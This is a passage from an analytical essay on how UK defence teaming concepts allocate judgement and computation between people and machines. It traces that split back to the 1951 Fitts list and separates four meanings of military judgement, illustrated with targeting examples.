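# The division of labour between humans and machines in UK defence teaming concepts

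## The Fitts list and the idea of allocating functions

Human-machine teaming means organising military work so that people and AI or robotic systems work together on a task. In UK defence documents on teaming, people tend to be given judgement, interpreting context and planning in ambiguous situations, while machines are given computing, sorting and tasks that need speed. The thinking behind this division goes back to a table in a 1951 American report on air traffic control. Engineers call the table the Fitts list, after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts.

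Function allocation is deciding which parts of a system's work a person does and which a machine does. For example, a camera on a mast might overlook the road into a patrol base. Someone or something must watch the picture, notice that a vehicle has appeared, work out what kind it is, decide whether it threatens the base, and then sound the alarm or hold off. One soldier with a screen can do all of this. Alternatively, software can do the watching, the noticing and perhaps the identifying, and leave a sergeant to decide about the threat. Or software can do everything, including sounding the alarm, while the sergeant looks on, ready to cancel it. These designs differ only in their allocation of functions, and the designer needs some basis for choosing between them.

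The obvious way to divide work between humans and machines is by skill. If software notices vehicles sooner than a tired soldier does, the software should watch for them, and if the sergeant is better at telling a lost farmer from an attacker, the sergeant should make that judgement. The 1951 Fitts report gave this reasoning its standard form, although it treated the reasoning much more cautiously than many later works did.

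### The report of 1951

The question of how to allocate functions between humans and machines arose from congestion at airports. Controllers at the time kept arriving aircraft apart by sending them on wide detours or stacking them at different heights, and delays occasionally ran to several hours. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts, Henneman and colleagues drew up a long-range programme of psychological research for the Air Navigation Development Board, the American body that was planning new equipment. They reasoned that planning research on human operators required some idea of what future operators would do.

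Ten psychologists from six private and two government laboratories wrote the report. They produced most of the first draft in ten days in August 1950, then revised it three times, with criticism from more than twenty-five other specialists. Most of its 84 pages concern cockpit displays, airport lighting, voice radio and research methods. The comparison of people with machines fills only a few pages of the third chapter.

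That chapter opens with four possible futures. In the first, traffic control is fully automatic and people only build and maintain the equipment. In the second, people monitor an automatic system and take over when it fails. In the third, a semi-automatic system does most of the work but leaves certain critical functions to people. Fitts and colleagues thought that research for this kind of system should centre on reasoning, judgement, planning and decision making. In the fourth, people stay in charge much as before, with better displays and computers to help them. To help choose between these futures, Fitts and colleagues asked what people and machines could each do better than the other. They listed eleven statements, six about people's strengths and five about machines'.

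| People appeared to surpass the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 appeared to surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| **Improvising and working flexibly** | Holding information for a short time and then wiping it completely |
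| Keeping a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part when they need it | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| **Inductive reasoning** | Doing many different things at once |
| **Exercising judgement** | |

The entries in bold are the three closest to what defence planners now reserve for people. People were considered more flexible because they try many kinds of solution to a hard problem, while a machine could attempt only those its designer had planned for. Inductive reasoning meant forming a new general principle from many observations, as Einstein did, and nobody had built a machine that could do it.

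Fitts and colleagues explained judgement at the greatest length. They called it a "nebulous" ability and, oddly, attributed it largely to memory. An experienced controller may meet an emergency unlike any earlier one, but he can draw on similar cases he has seen or heard about, and good judgement develops from these. Judgement and memory were so close in their account that the summary at the front of the report gives "memory" as the sixth human strength, where the full list has "judgment".

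The evidence for the eleven statements was uneven. Some of it came from measurement. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would respond much faster. On the human side, the eye could see the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. The three entries in bold had much less support from measurement. They rested mainly on the fact that no machine of the day could do such things. That was a sound enough reason to put them in the human column in 1951, but it was weak evidence of how long they would stay there.

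### Description, forecast and rule

Replying to critics in a dispute over the future of their field, de Winter and Eisma (2025) argue in *Ergonomics and human factors* that people have critiqued the 1951 report more often than they have read it. As a result, three different things are now called the Fitts list.

The table describes where people and "present-day machines" each "appear" to surpass the other, so it could be right when it was written and wrong in a later year. Fitts and colleagues wrote that the psychological evidence was fairly complete on some points, but that on others they had little better than informed opinion. They called the comparison a starting point and wanted much more specific information before anyone tried to determine the best division of labour.

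Fitts and his colleagues declined to predict that people would keep their lead over machines. They wrote that any such list needs the hedge that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and that nobody had *yet* built a machine that could exercise judgement. They did predict, correctly, that people would have intensive duties in air traffic control for many years. But that prediction was about jobs, which controllers can keep for reasons of cost, law or public trust long after a machine has overtaken them at parts of the work.

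*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) states the literal reading of the list as a rule that each function should go to whichever of human or machine performs it better. The later nickname MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at") encourages this reading. The 1951 report came close to the same rule. It observed that whoever decides to develop a machine for some operation has usually already decided that a machine can do the job better, faster or more reliably than a man. But it added that few principles existed for reaching such decisions, and it made the search for them the first objective of the research programme.

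They also named several grounds for allocation other than who is better at the task. They supposed that for any fixed budget one combination of human and machine parts would be the most efficient, and that finding it was partly an economic problem. Training costs mattered, as did the short working life of controllers, many of whom regarded fifteen years as a long time in the job. They hardly mentioned ability when discussing how to divide work between people. Instead, they recommended giving decisions to the best-informed person, close to where the information arises, and making sure nobody carries too much of the load. A designer who applied the same test to the patrol base would first ask who can see the road and who knows which farmers use it.

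The argument for a standing division of labour, in which judgement goes to people because they are better at it, rests on three premises. The first is that people are better at judgement, context and planning, that machines are better at computing, and that this will last. The second is that a designer can split these functions up and assign them one by one without changing any of them. The third is that a team divided in this way does better than the person or the machine alone. The 1951 Fitts list supports the comparison in the first premise for the machines of 1951, but it does not support the claim that the comparison will last, or the other two premises. It also does not bear on the separate argument that some decisions belong to people whoever is more skilled at them.

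### Monitoring, takeover and loss of skill

Applying the rule literally tends to give the machine the routine work, which it does better, and leave the person to watch the machine and step in when something unusual happens. Fitts and colleagues thought this was one of the worst arrangements available.

They reasoned that people who have little to do for long stretches become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. But someone who takes over in an emergency cannot decide sensibly without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. The monitor therefore has to stay alert and fully informed all the time, in the kind of work that makes alertness hardest. An alarm at the moment of failure does not solve the problem, because the monitor may still not know what has been going on. Skill also decays. A pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some of the ability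 to fly by hand, and one who always lands automatically may be out of practice when the equipment breaks.

As a remedy, Fitts and his colleagues proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people. Railways had long relied on men to keep trains moving and on mainly automatic equipment to prevent collisions. Similarly, a device could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. People would keep the active work, which should also be interesting, and the machine would catch their most dangerous mistakes. This allocation could not be derived from the eleven statements, because it depends on how a job affects the person doing it.

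In 1951 the evidence that people are poor monitors was thin enough for Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, to warn in the foreword that not everyone would agree they are so poor at it. The report treated the claim as a hypothesis and proposed checking it in power plants and military lookout posts, where men already did this work. Later research has largely supported it. *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (de Winter and Hancock, 2021) reviews that research and reports that people who supervise automation risk losing attention and track of the situation, and that a sudden failure can overload them. Drivers who have been doing something else cannot efficiently take back control when an automated car meets a situation it cannot resolve. Some airline pilots now fly by hand for only a few hours a year.

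The report also has a more hopeful passage about people under pressure, based on much weaker evidence. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely under the load of calls during disasters, and informed opinion was that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues offered this as a reason to keep people in a system to supplement machines, but they also called the generalisation highly problematical.

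These warnings are hard to reconcile with the table a few pages later. The table treats abilities as fixed, but the warnings are about abilities that change when a machine takes over neighbouring work. Later critics used this difficulty to argue against dividing functions at all. The sergeant at the patrol base may well be better than the software at judging threats, but the table cannot be used to predict whether he will still be better after six months of looking up only when the software alerts him.

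### Why the list has lasted

Fitts later criticised the table. In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

In the same article, Fitts argued that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should then be able to build a device that performs it as well or better. Where no machine can match a person, he wrote, the failure "simply indicates our ignorance" of basic psychology. This argument is more damaging because it makes the human column a list of unsolved research problems, and entries should leave it as the research succeeds. Fitts assumed that understanding had to come first. Machine learning, in which a program extracts its own rules from examples, has since let engineers build machines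 for work that nobody can fully explain, so the column can also shrink without that understanding.

The list has nonetheless survived its critics and its own editor. A 1997 review found that it and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. De Winter and Dodou argue that it has lasted because it works as a simple scientific theory of the allocations that designers have already made. They do not offer it as a guide to making new ones. They judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their models.

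Critics have attacked the list hardest on its *plausibility*. It leaves out fatigue, motivation, cost, learning and differences between individuals. It also has no place for tasks that humans and machines perform equally well, that neither performs well, or that could pass back and forth during the work. De Winter and Dodou grant the omissions but reply that models which include these factors apply to very few situations. Their example is a system that uses a car driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long to wait between messages to the driver. The calculation is precise but may not hold outside the laboratory. A theory needs plausible assumptions more than complete ones, and they think the list's central assumption, that designers automate a function when the machine does it better, is plausible.

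On *explanatory adequacy*, the eleven statements do not contradict each other, and they rest on the psychology of information processing, which became a leading approach in the field. Nehemiah Jordan, one of the list's harshest critics, accepted in 1963 that the facts in all its versions were correct. The list clearly meets the criteria of *interpretability* and *simplicity*. De Winter and Dodou could find nothing shorter except slogans, such as leaving the big picture to people and the details to the computer.

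*Descriptive adequacy* means fit with real systems. The claim is that designers in aviation, robotics and car driving have divided the work as the list would suggest, with machines collecting data and running the automatic controls, and operators identifying the state of the system, diagnosing, planning and deciding. The fit is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks if the list was the technique that designers used most, because some of the fit then comes from designers having followed the list.

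The remaining criterion, *generalisability*, includes whether the list holds good over time, and de Winter and Dodou themselves describe it as more arguable. They acknowledged in 2011 that computers could beat people at chess and, under certain conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips, and that statistical prediction was competing with human judgement. They still defended the list because artificial intelligence had not delivered what its promoters promised in the 1960s, and because people in highly automated systems still perceived the patterns, reasoned inductively and improvised. This was a reasonable assessment of the machines of 2011, but it is the part of their defence that goes out of date fastest.

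Jordan had objected that the more comparable people and machines become, the less anyone needs the people. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities that nobody can describe in mechanical terms, and they cite the 1951 remark that no machine could reason inductively. This creates another tension in their argument, because they count machine learning as inductive reasoning when they discuss the progress of computers.

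The theory survives only as the observation that functions pass to machines as machines become better at them. This describes fairly well how engineers have behaved, but people have no permanent claim under it to any function in the left-hand column. If a machine came to have better judgement than an officer, the theory in this form would predict that judgement would be automated. Anyone who wants to keep judgement in human hands for good will have to show that people will remain better at it, or find a reason that does not depend on skill.

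### Opinion in 2015

Several of the human entries looked doubtful well before the current generation of AI. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 master's students in engineering and 2,948 people in 103 countries to choose, for each of the eleven statements, whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans. The students answered with an electronic voting system, and the others were reached through an online crowdsourcing service.

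The results put machines ahead on three abilities that Fitts and colleagues had given to people in 1951: detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, and long-term memory. They did not reverse the 1951 list on improvisation, inductive reasoning or judgement. De Winter and Hancock add that some of the apparent disagreement disappears on a closer reading of the 1951 text. For instance, Fitts and colleagues had already noted that instruments could respond to wavelengths that people cannot see or hear.

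The survey recorded what a large and varied group of people believed in 2015, and did not compare people and machines on the same task. Its statements specify no task or device, so two respondents could disagree about detection and both be right if one was thinking of a thermal camera and the other of a telephone. The answers also reflect their date, since most respondents would have had no experience of a computer that could draft or discuss a plan.

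The 1951 account treated judgement as largely a matter of storing experience and recalling the right piece of it. The 2015 respondents assigned storage and recall to machines but not judgement, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Either they understood judgement as something other than recalling past cases, or the word was too vague for the vote to show much.

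## What UK teaming documents assign to people and to machines

Three years after that survey, the UK Ministry of Defence published its own comparison, which takes up a few paragraphs in the fourth chapter of *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), also known as Joint Concept Note 1/18. A joint concept note guides the long-term development of the armed forces and gives no orders to units. This one looks ahead to 2035 and covers what the Ministry calls remote and automated systems (drones, ground robots and uncrewed vessels) and the AI they depend on.

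In May 2026, the Ministry's web page for the note still carried no withdrawal notice. In December 2023, the Ministry archived a companion paper, *Future Force Concept* (2017), to which the note is formally subordinate. In September 2025, it withdrew another, *Future of Command and Control* (2017), but listed the 2018 note among the documents that underpin its newer concept for command and control.

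### The comparison of 2018

The UK Ministry of Defence proposed judging how easily a task can be automated by how readily someone can codify it. It criticised the common assumption that tasks requiring more mental effort are harder to automate. Building a machine to do a task is more likely to succeed when the task has clear rules, clear measures of success and clear features for the machine to recognise. Accountancy, insurance estimates, legal document review and medical diagnosis are difficult and often well paid, but by this test they are much more open to automation than waiting at tables or caring for the elderly.

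This rule of thumb is less demanding than the Fitts list because it concerns only whether a machine can do a task, not whether a person would do it better. It also has a weakness, because machine learning undermines the Ministry's conclusion that actions people struggle to comprehend will be very difficult to codify and therefore to automate. Machine learning also undermines a similar assumption that Fitts made in 1962. The Ministry knew about machine learning, and in a footnote it described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess at the highest level in four hours by playing only against itself.

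It then listed what computer algorithms do well and what they do less well.

| Algorithms are good at | Algorithms are not as good at |
|---|---|
| Sorting and searching large amounts of structured data, such as documents or records about people | Understanding complex unstructured data, such as images, sounds or the layout of a place |
| Deterministic analysis, such as counting, classifying and playing games | Non-deterministic analysis, such as making sense of a road scene or predicting what people will do |
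| Predictable mechanical work, such as manufacturing, flying and driving | Dexterous work, such as handling soft objects or anything that depends on touch |

Both columns describe machines. The Ministry inferred from the right-hand column that people are better than machines at understanding context, because algorithms struggle with uncertainty and ambiguity. It expected this to remain true "for a long time".

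Some entries were questionable from the start. The Ministry listed images among the things algorithms handle less well, but acknowledged in the same paragraph that machines were increasingly outperforming people at image recognition. Driving is in the left-hand column and making sense of a road scene is in the right-hand one, although nobody can drive safely in traffic without understanding the scene.

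The Ministry gave two main reasons why people lead machines in understanding context. A program trained on established data tends to fail when it meets something very different, whereas a person adapts a familiar skill and produces a rough answer that is likely to work better. Programs can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases an old skill. These were real weaknesses in the systems of 2018. But the only research the Ministry cited for this passage was on forgetting. It cited no experiment in which officers and software assessed the same situation, and it did not estimate how long "a long time" would be.

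Its main example was a soldier on foot, assaulting through a town. He has to decide whether the figure in front of him is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun. He also has to open doors, climb ropes and ladders, and shift debris. The Ministry expected roles like this to be among the last to be automated. The example combines two human advantages, judgement and dexterity. Dexterity doesn't help the soldier tell a child from a combatant, and software that could tell them apart might advise him through a camera. A staff officer planning an operation at a desk has only the advantage of judgement, so the example makes a stronger case for human riflemen than for human planners.

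The Ministry also gave legal and political reasons for sending people, which would apply even if robots performed just as well. The Chinese navy once seized an American underwater drone and kept it for five days. International law is unclear about the status of such craft, and the Ministry thought the Chinese would probably have treated a crewed warship differently. It also doubted that allies, adversaries or the public would see deploying robots as the same commitment as putting soldiers on the ground.

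### Narrow AI and the remainder

The Fitts report confined its comparison to the machines of its day, and the UK Ministry of Defence similarly limited its note to "the era of narrow AI". Narrow AI is software optimised for particular tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence is a machine that can do everything a human brain can do just as well. The Ministry wrote that the note's assumptions and deductions will stop being valid when, or if, we approach general intelligence.

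The 2018 comparison should therefore stop applying as general intelligence approaches, some time before it arrives, but the Ministry gave no test for recognising when that happens. A general-purpose language model of 2026 can draft orders, write software and discuss a plan without being rebuilt for each task, so it is hardly narrow in the Ministry's sense, but it does not do everything a brain does either. Planners who rely on the comparison have to decide, without help from the definitions, whether it still applies.

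The Ministry also rejected a literal reading of the Fitts list, or at least the usual result of one. It warned against automating whatever can be automated and leaving the rest to people, because this tends to produce systems that are cheap but less resilient and less effective. In that passage, it explained only that resilience depends on adaptability and on understanding what people and machines each do best.

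The previous chapter explained this more fully. In it, the Ministry largely repeated the 1951 warnings that people who monitor machines become inattentive and lose their skills, and gave the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as the textbook case. It added that automated systems have harder limits than people do, and that close to those limits they may fail catastrophically or hand the problem to an unprepared operator.

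The Ministry rejected the idea of designing a job from the tasks left over after automation, but its own reasoning still partly relies on it. It identified what people are good at mainly by listing what algorithms do badly, so the human share of the work would shrink if algorithms overcame some of those weaknesses.

### Varying the automation during an operation

The UK Ministry of Defence wanted operators to reassign functions between people and machines as they worked, instead of following a fixed list that assigns each function once. For example, a person might fly a drone and then hand control to its software five minutes later.

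The reason was a shortage of human attention. In a force with many more machines than people, an operator who is busy piloting a simple drone, or struggling with a complicated one, may have no capacity left for higher-level thinking. In 2016 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the government's military research agency, and the defence company QinetiQ ran trials of how many systems one operator could handle. Operators coped with four or five at once as long as none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, for example, but flying one aircraft through complex terrain while avoiding threats took all their attention, and they then ignored the other systems, intentionally or not. One operator can handle many more machines if the machines coordinate among themselves. In other trials, operators effectively controlled swarms of 80 or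 more drones that appeared to them as a single entity.

The Ministry concluded that operators should be able to increase automation quickly and "park" machines on lower-risk tasks that suit them. This would free people for important work and for tasks that are ambiguous or depend on context. This basis for dividing tasks differs from that of the Fitts list. Operators who fly better than the autopilot may still be right to hand over the controls if their attention is more useful elsewhere. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. It assigns people the work where their limited time does the most good, even if they are no better at that work than the machine.

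The scheme relies on automated alerts that give the operator enough time to understand the situation, decide and act. Fitts and colleagues had doubted that an alarm could do this for someone who had lost track of events. The Ministry required the alerts but cited no trial in which they had worked.

The same passage contains the note's firmest assignment to people: "Risk is assessed within context, and will remain a human responsibility." This may mean that people should assess risk because they understand context better than machines do, in which case the assignment could change as software improves. It may also mean that somebody must answer for the result, however good the software becomes. The Ministry did not distinguish between these reasons. It then described a commander who balances the risk of an action against the mass, speed and precision that machines offer, and adjusts the automation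 accordingly. It regarded this as the future form of mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose how to achieve it.

### Augment, parallel and supersede

The UK Ministry of Defence expected remote and automated systems to improve exponentially. It thought this made dates impossible to predict with any confidence, but it foresaw three overlapping phases.

In the first, called *augment*, machines add to existing forces with little change to their structure. People operate most of them by remote control, and software does narrow jobs such as recognising faces. Uncrewed systems spread fastest in surveillance, cyber operations and data processing.

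In the *parallel* phase, machines work beside older equipment as its equals. Cheap drones watch more ground for longer, and they collect so many pictures and signals that the forces have to automate the sorting and rely on decision-support software. Using machines for surveillance therefore changes the work of the people who interpret the results, and creates a need for more machines to help them.

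In the *supersede* phase, some present equipment becomes obsolete. This can happen directly, as when uncrewed combat aircraft react faster than pilots, have more endurance and anticipate tactics better. The Ministry pointed out that an AI running on a computer costing as little as $35 was already dominating American fighter pilots in simulated combat. It can also happen indirectly. Heavy armoured vehicles burn so much fuel that they become a liability if drone swarms destroy their fuel tankers.

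The model for this was the decline of the battleship. Between the world wars, navies spent most of their money on battleships, which almost tripled in displacement and doubled the range of their main guns but did essentially the same job as before. Aircraft started as scouts for those guns, then fought alongside them, and by 1941, flying from carriers, they dominated naval warfare.

These phases make the note far less static than a table of abilities, but they describe changes in equipment. Admirals, for example, continued to command fleets after carriers superseded battleships. The Ministry expected some human roles to disappear along with the platforms they served, but it did not consider whether software might supersede an officer's judgement as aircraft superseded guns. It came close when it mentioned tactical anticipation, since a pilot's sense of what an opponent will do next is a form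 of judgement.

### The division in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the Ministry's concepts centre released *Command and control in the future*, a series of five short papers. They introduced the thinking for a larger concept note on command and control, which is the work of directing and coordinating forces. The fourth paper, *Decision-making*, by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, came out in May. The centre issued the papers unedited, so they are weaker evidence of settled policy than the 2018 note.

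Walker and Smeddle place decisions on a scale that runs from people deciding alone to machines deciding alone. Time, risk, law, trust and the available data help determine where a decision falls. Walker and Smeddle expect the boundary between human and machine decisions to keep blurring. In the middle of the scale, people supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns and make recommendations. They consider AI suited to complex problems that can be solved by analysis, and human thinking suited to uncertainty, where creativity, intuition and experience matter.

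Drawing on philosophers and neuroscientists, they also argue that machines without general intelligence can acquire knowledge but cannot understand it. The 2018 comparison did not use this argument. The claim may be true, but it does not establish that people make better decisions. A forecast of an enemy's next move can be accurate whether or not the forecaster understands anything, and a planner might reasonably prefer a machine's accurate forecasts to poor ones from a colleague who understands far more.

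Walker and Smeddle describe human thinking less favourably than the Ministry did in 2018, when it considered it a strength that people can use existing skills to approximate an answer to a new problem. They write that the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly generally work well but can lead to errors in novel or ambiguous situations. The division of labour reserves these same situations for people. Walker and Smeddle add that researchers have identified more than a hundred cognitive biases, and that a rigid military hierarchy may also encourage deference to authority.

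The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), or Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25, gives machines a larger part. It looks ahead only to about 2030, because the Ministry expected rapid changes in technology and the operating environment over the next decade to invalidate key assumptions. Paragraph 2.5 keeps people at the heart of command and control for three reasons: to use their judgement, to maintain ethical boundaries, and to provide resilience when technology is degraded or lost. Only the first reason depends on people being better at the work, while the third requires them to be able to do it without the machines.

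Paragraph 3.7 then calls for AI tools that help people make sense of ambiguity at machine speed. The Ministry also wanted these tools to guard against faulty decisions and breaches of policy and law. Ambiguity, which in 2018 had been the main thing that algorithms could not handle, had become a reason to build them by 2025. The Ministry still warned that AI is expensive, can fail and is open to deception.

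The Ministry offered three examples. In the first, software assesses how the parties to a crisis see the situation and are likely to react. The Ministry described current assessments of this kind as very subjective and limited by human cognition. In the second, software proposes decisive conditions, the circumstances a force must bring about to reach its final objective. The Ministry wrote that planning without AI cannot match a machine's speed or the number of factors it considers. In the third, software follows the staff's discussion, records the reasoning and points out inconsistencies.

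All three involve work that the 2018 comparison gave to people. It listed predicting human behaviour among the things algorithms do less well, although the Ministry already expected AI to support planning in headquarters by modelling threats and an opponent's responses. The 2025 examples are proposals based on research suggesting that such tools could plausibly be built, and the Ministry gave no results for how well they perform.

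It also accepted that algorithms could replace some command and control activities altogether. Its overall aim was for AI to enhance human thinking while a person keeps control and accountability. The person's role now depends less on interpreting events better than the machine than it did in 2018, and more on being accountable for the decision.

### Where the comparison came from

Some of this material can be traced to the Fitts list of 1951. In paragraph 14 of their paper, Walker and Smeddle quote the claim that people are better than machines at improvising and using flexible procedures, exercising judgement and reasoning inductively, while machines are better at responding quickly, routine tasks and deductive reasoning. All six items are among the list's eleven statements.

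The quotation keeps only the three human strengths that the 2015 respondents still assigned to people. It omits the three they assigned to machines, including pattern recognition, which Walker and Smeddle also assign to machines just before the quotation. It also omits the caution expressed in 1951 and states the contrast as a fact about humans and machines in general.

Walker and Smeddle credit the sentence to Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, an article on new approaches to designing systems of people and machines. According to an online summary, the article criticises the Fitts list and offers an "Un-Fitts list" in its place. If that is right, the sentence probably described the view that Hoffman and colleagues were criticising, and the British defence paper presents it as though it were their finding.

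The link between the Fitts list and the 2018 note is weaker. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote of understanding "what humans are best at and what machines are best at", which is very close to the list's nickname, MABA-MABA. But the chapter containing the comparison does not cite Fitts, and its categories differ. It omits memory and inductive reasoning, which are on the 1951 list, and includes dexterity and road scenes, which are not. The general idea was also already in circulation. In August 2017 the UK government's *Challenge 3*, a call for research proposals, asked for ways to "exploit the particular strengths of our people and technology" because operators were reaching their cognitive limits. Planners could have drawn the comparison from common knowledge in human factors, where the list had been standard for decades, or by thinking about the problem themselves.

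The UK Ministry of Defence named both the 2018 note and Walker and Smeddle's paper as documents underpinning its 2025 concept. Its planners therefore drew on the earlier work in general, though they may not have taken any particular claim about judgement from it.

### The allocation argument

None of these documents sets out its case for the division step by step. Together, their reasons based on skill form the allocation argument, which holds that judgement should be given to people because they are better at it. It has three premises. The comparison premise is that people are better at judgement, context and planning, machines are better at computing, and this will last. The separation premise is that designers can assign these functions one by one without changing them. The combination premise is that the divided team outperforms the person or the machine alone.

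The comparison premise has the most explicit support. In paragraphs 4.5 to 4.7 of the 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence said that humans were better than machines at understanding context and expected them to remain so. Walker and Smeddle repeated the contrast in their opening paragraph and in paragraph 14, and the Ministry appealed to human judgement again in paragraph 2.5 of the 2025 concept. The claim that the human lead will last is the weak part of the premise. In 2018 the Ministry gave a condition under which the lead would end, and by 2025 it was declining to plan for command and control much beyond 2030.

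No one explicitly defends the separation premise, but the Ministry relied on something like it in paragraph 4.11 of the 2018 note, where operators hand suitable tasks to machines and keep the contextual ones. Walker and Smeddle did the same when they assigned context to people and data processing to machines. The Ministry's warnings about inattentive operators and fading skills count against the premise, as the 1951 warnings did.

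The UK Ministry of Defence based its premise that people and machines work better together on a 2005 chess tournament, in which two amateurs with three computers beat stronger players and machines (paragraph 4.1). It added lessons from American air defence and British work on variable autonomy, and took these to show that people who are well integrated into a system protect it from catastrophic error (paragraph 4.2). Walker and Smeddle also expected a mixed team to make better-informed and more efficient decisions, but they offered no measurements.

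The authority argument holds that some decisions belong to people, regardless of whether people or machines are more skilled at them. It draws on the second meaning of the sentence about risk in paragraph 4.9 of the 2018 note, and on paragraph 4.19, where the Ministry of Defence asked for meaningful human accountability and warned that AI could filter information to the point where a person's choice was an illusion. In paragraphs 21 and 22, Walker and Smeddle wrote that it is difficult to trace blame for a machine's decision. In paragraphs 4.20 and 4.21 of the 2025 concept, the Ministry insisted on human control and called military decision-making by autonomous systems alone an unlikely and unwanted legal outcome.

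The authority argument can hold even if all three premises fail, but only if its reasons do not depend on skill. Its legal reasons may depend on skill. In paragraph 4.22 of the 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence considered the possibility that some highly automated weapons would prove better at complying with the law of armed conflict, including its requirement to distinguish combatants from civilians. A state might then find it difficult to justify *not* using them.

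## Four meanings of judgement

Whether a machine could follow the law of armed conflict better than a soldier depends on which of the soldier's abilities the law requires. Defence writers tend to call all of them judgement. The US Army War College Press wrote in its foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) that armies will not gain an advantage by replacing "military judgment with faster computation". (According to a note beneath the foreword, AI helped to create the text.) Judgement covers at least four things, and people could be better than machines at some of them and worse at others.

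*Estimation* means giving a probability to a claim about the present or future that the available information does not settle. *Recognition* means working out from context what kind of situation one is in, and so which facts matter and which possibilities deserve attention. *Weighing* means deciding how good or bad the possible outcomes are relative to each other. *Authority* means having the right to make the decision and the duty to answer for it.

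British intelligence analysts use "judgement" to mean estimation. Under the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), an analyst who judges an attack "likely" puts its probability at roughly 55 to 75 per cent, and one who judges it "a remote chance" puts it at no more than about 5 per cent. The analyst separately rates confidence in the basis for the estimate as high, moderate or low. The UK Ministry of Defence mainly meant recognition when it wrote, in its 2018 note on teaming, that machines are poor at "nuanced judgement" in complex or ambiguous contexts.

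In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg (2025) accepts that a drone may recognise targets with impressive accuracy, but argues that making choices about human lives goes beyond precision and "involves judgement". On this usage, much of what the Ministry counted as judgement in 2018 is only accuracy.

In official policy on weapons, judgement also involves the authority to decide. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, a 2023 US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that left no room for human judgement would break this rule even if it never hit the wrong target. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence similarly expects AI to provide speed and accuracy without being given "problematic levels of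 discretion or judgement". Discretion is permission to choose, and a person or machine does not gain it just by choosing well.

### The child with a gun

The soldier in the Ministry's example needs judgement in all four senses to tell a combatant from a child with a gun. He might enter a room and see a small figure holding a rifle.

He has to recognise what is going on in the room before he can tell which of the Ministry's two possibilities he faces. A family crouching in the corner, a dead fighter on the floor and a rifle held by the barrel all suggest a child who has just picked it up. Context may also show that neither possibility fits, since some children fight and an adult with a rifle may be trying to surrender it. A calculation confined to the two possibilities would miss both cases, however accurate its probabilities were.

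Once he has the right possibilities in mind, he estimates how likely each one is, especially how likely the figure is to shoot. He then has to weigh the outcomes. Two soldiers might agree that there is a one-in-five chance the figure is a harmless child, and still disagree about how much danger they and their comrades should accept to avoid killing one.

The soldier also has authority. His orders allow him to decide whether to fire, and he may have to explain his decision to an investigator afterwards. An interpreter beside him might have sharper eyes and understand the family better, but would have no right to order the shot. The UK Ministry of Defence took a similar view of software in an annex to the 2018 note, writing that no machine in the era of narrow AI has ethical or legal autonomy, since every machine works because a person set it a task.

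### A strike on a house

Proportionality is one of the four principles of the law of armed conflict that the UK Ministry of Defence listed in 2022, along with distinction, necessity and humanity. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The rule would apply, for example, if a commander wanted to strike a house from which enemy operators were flying attack drones, and families lived next door.

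| | What the commander has to settle | Whether later events can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | How many civilians are next door, whether their wall will hold, and whether the drone attacks will stop | Yes, over many strikes |
| Recognition | Whether the people gathering outside are fighters, mourners or a queue for bread | Often, if someone finds out afterwards |
| Weighing | How many civilian deaths would be excessive for stopping the drones | No, although others can check it for consistency |
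| Authority | Whether this commander may approve the strike, and who answers for it | No, because orders and law determine it |

Scoring an analyst's estimates takes many cases. If the analyst calls a hundred events likely, between 55 and 75 of them should happen. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested the judgement of about 2,000 national security officials and found them overconfident: they were right less often than their stated certainty implied. They were significantly more overconfident than participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and about as overconfident as people recruited through an online crowdsourcing service. Most national security organisations do not systematically collect the data needed to find and correct such errors. The study did not compare officials with machines, but it gives reason to doubt that working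 in national security makes people good at estimating.

Friedman cautions against reading too much into one judgement that turned out to be wrong. Even perfectly calibrated estimates of 80 per cent will be wrong one time in five.

Recognition is harder to score in a real operation than in an exercise because the commander sees the results of only one choice. He may never learn who was in the crowd if he strikes, or whether it was about to attack if he holds off. The designers of an exercise know who everyone is supposed to be, so they can score people and software on the same scenes.

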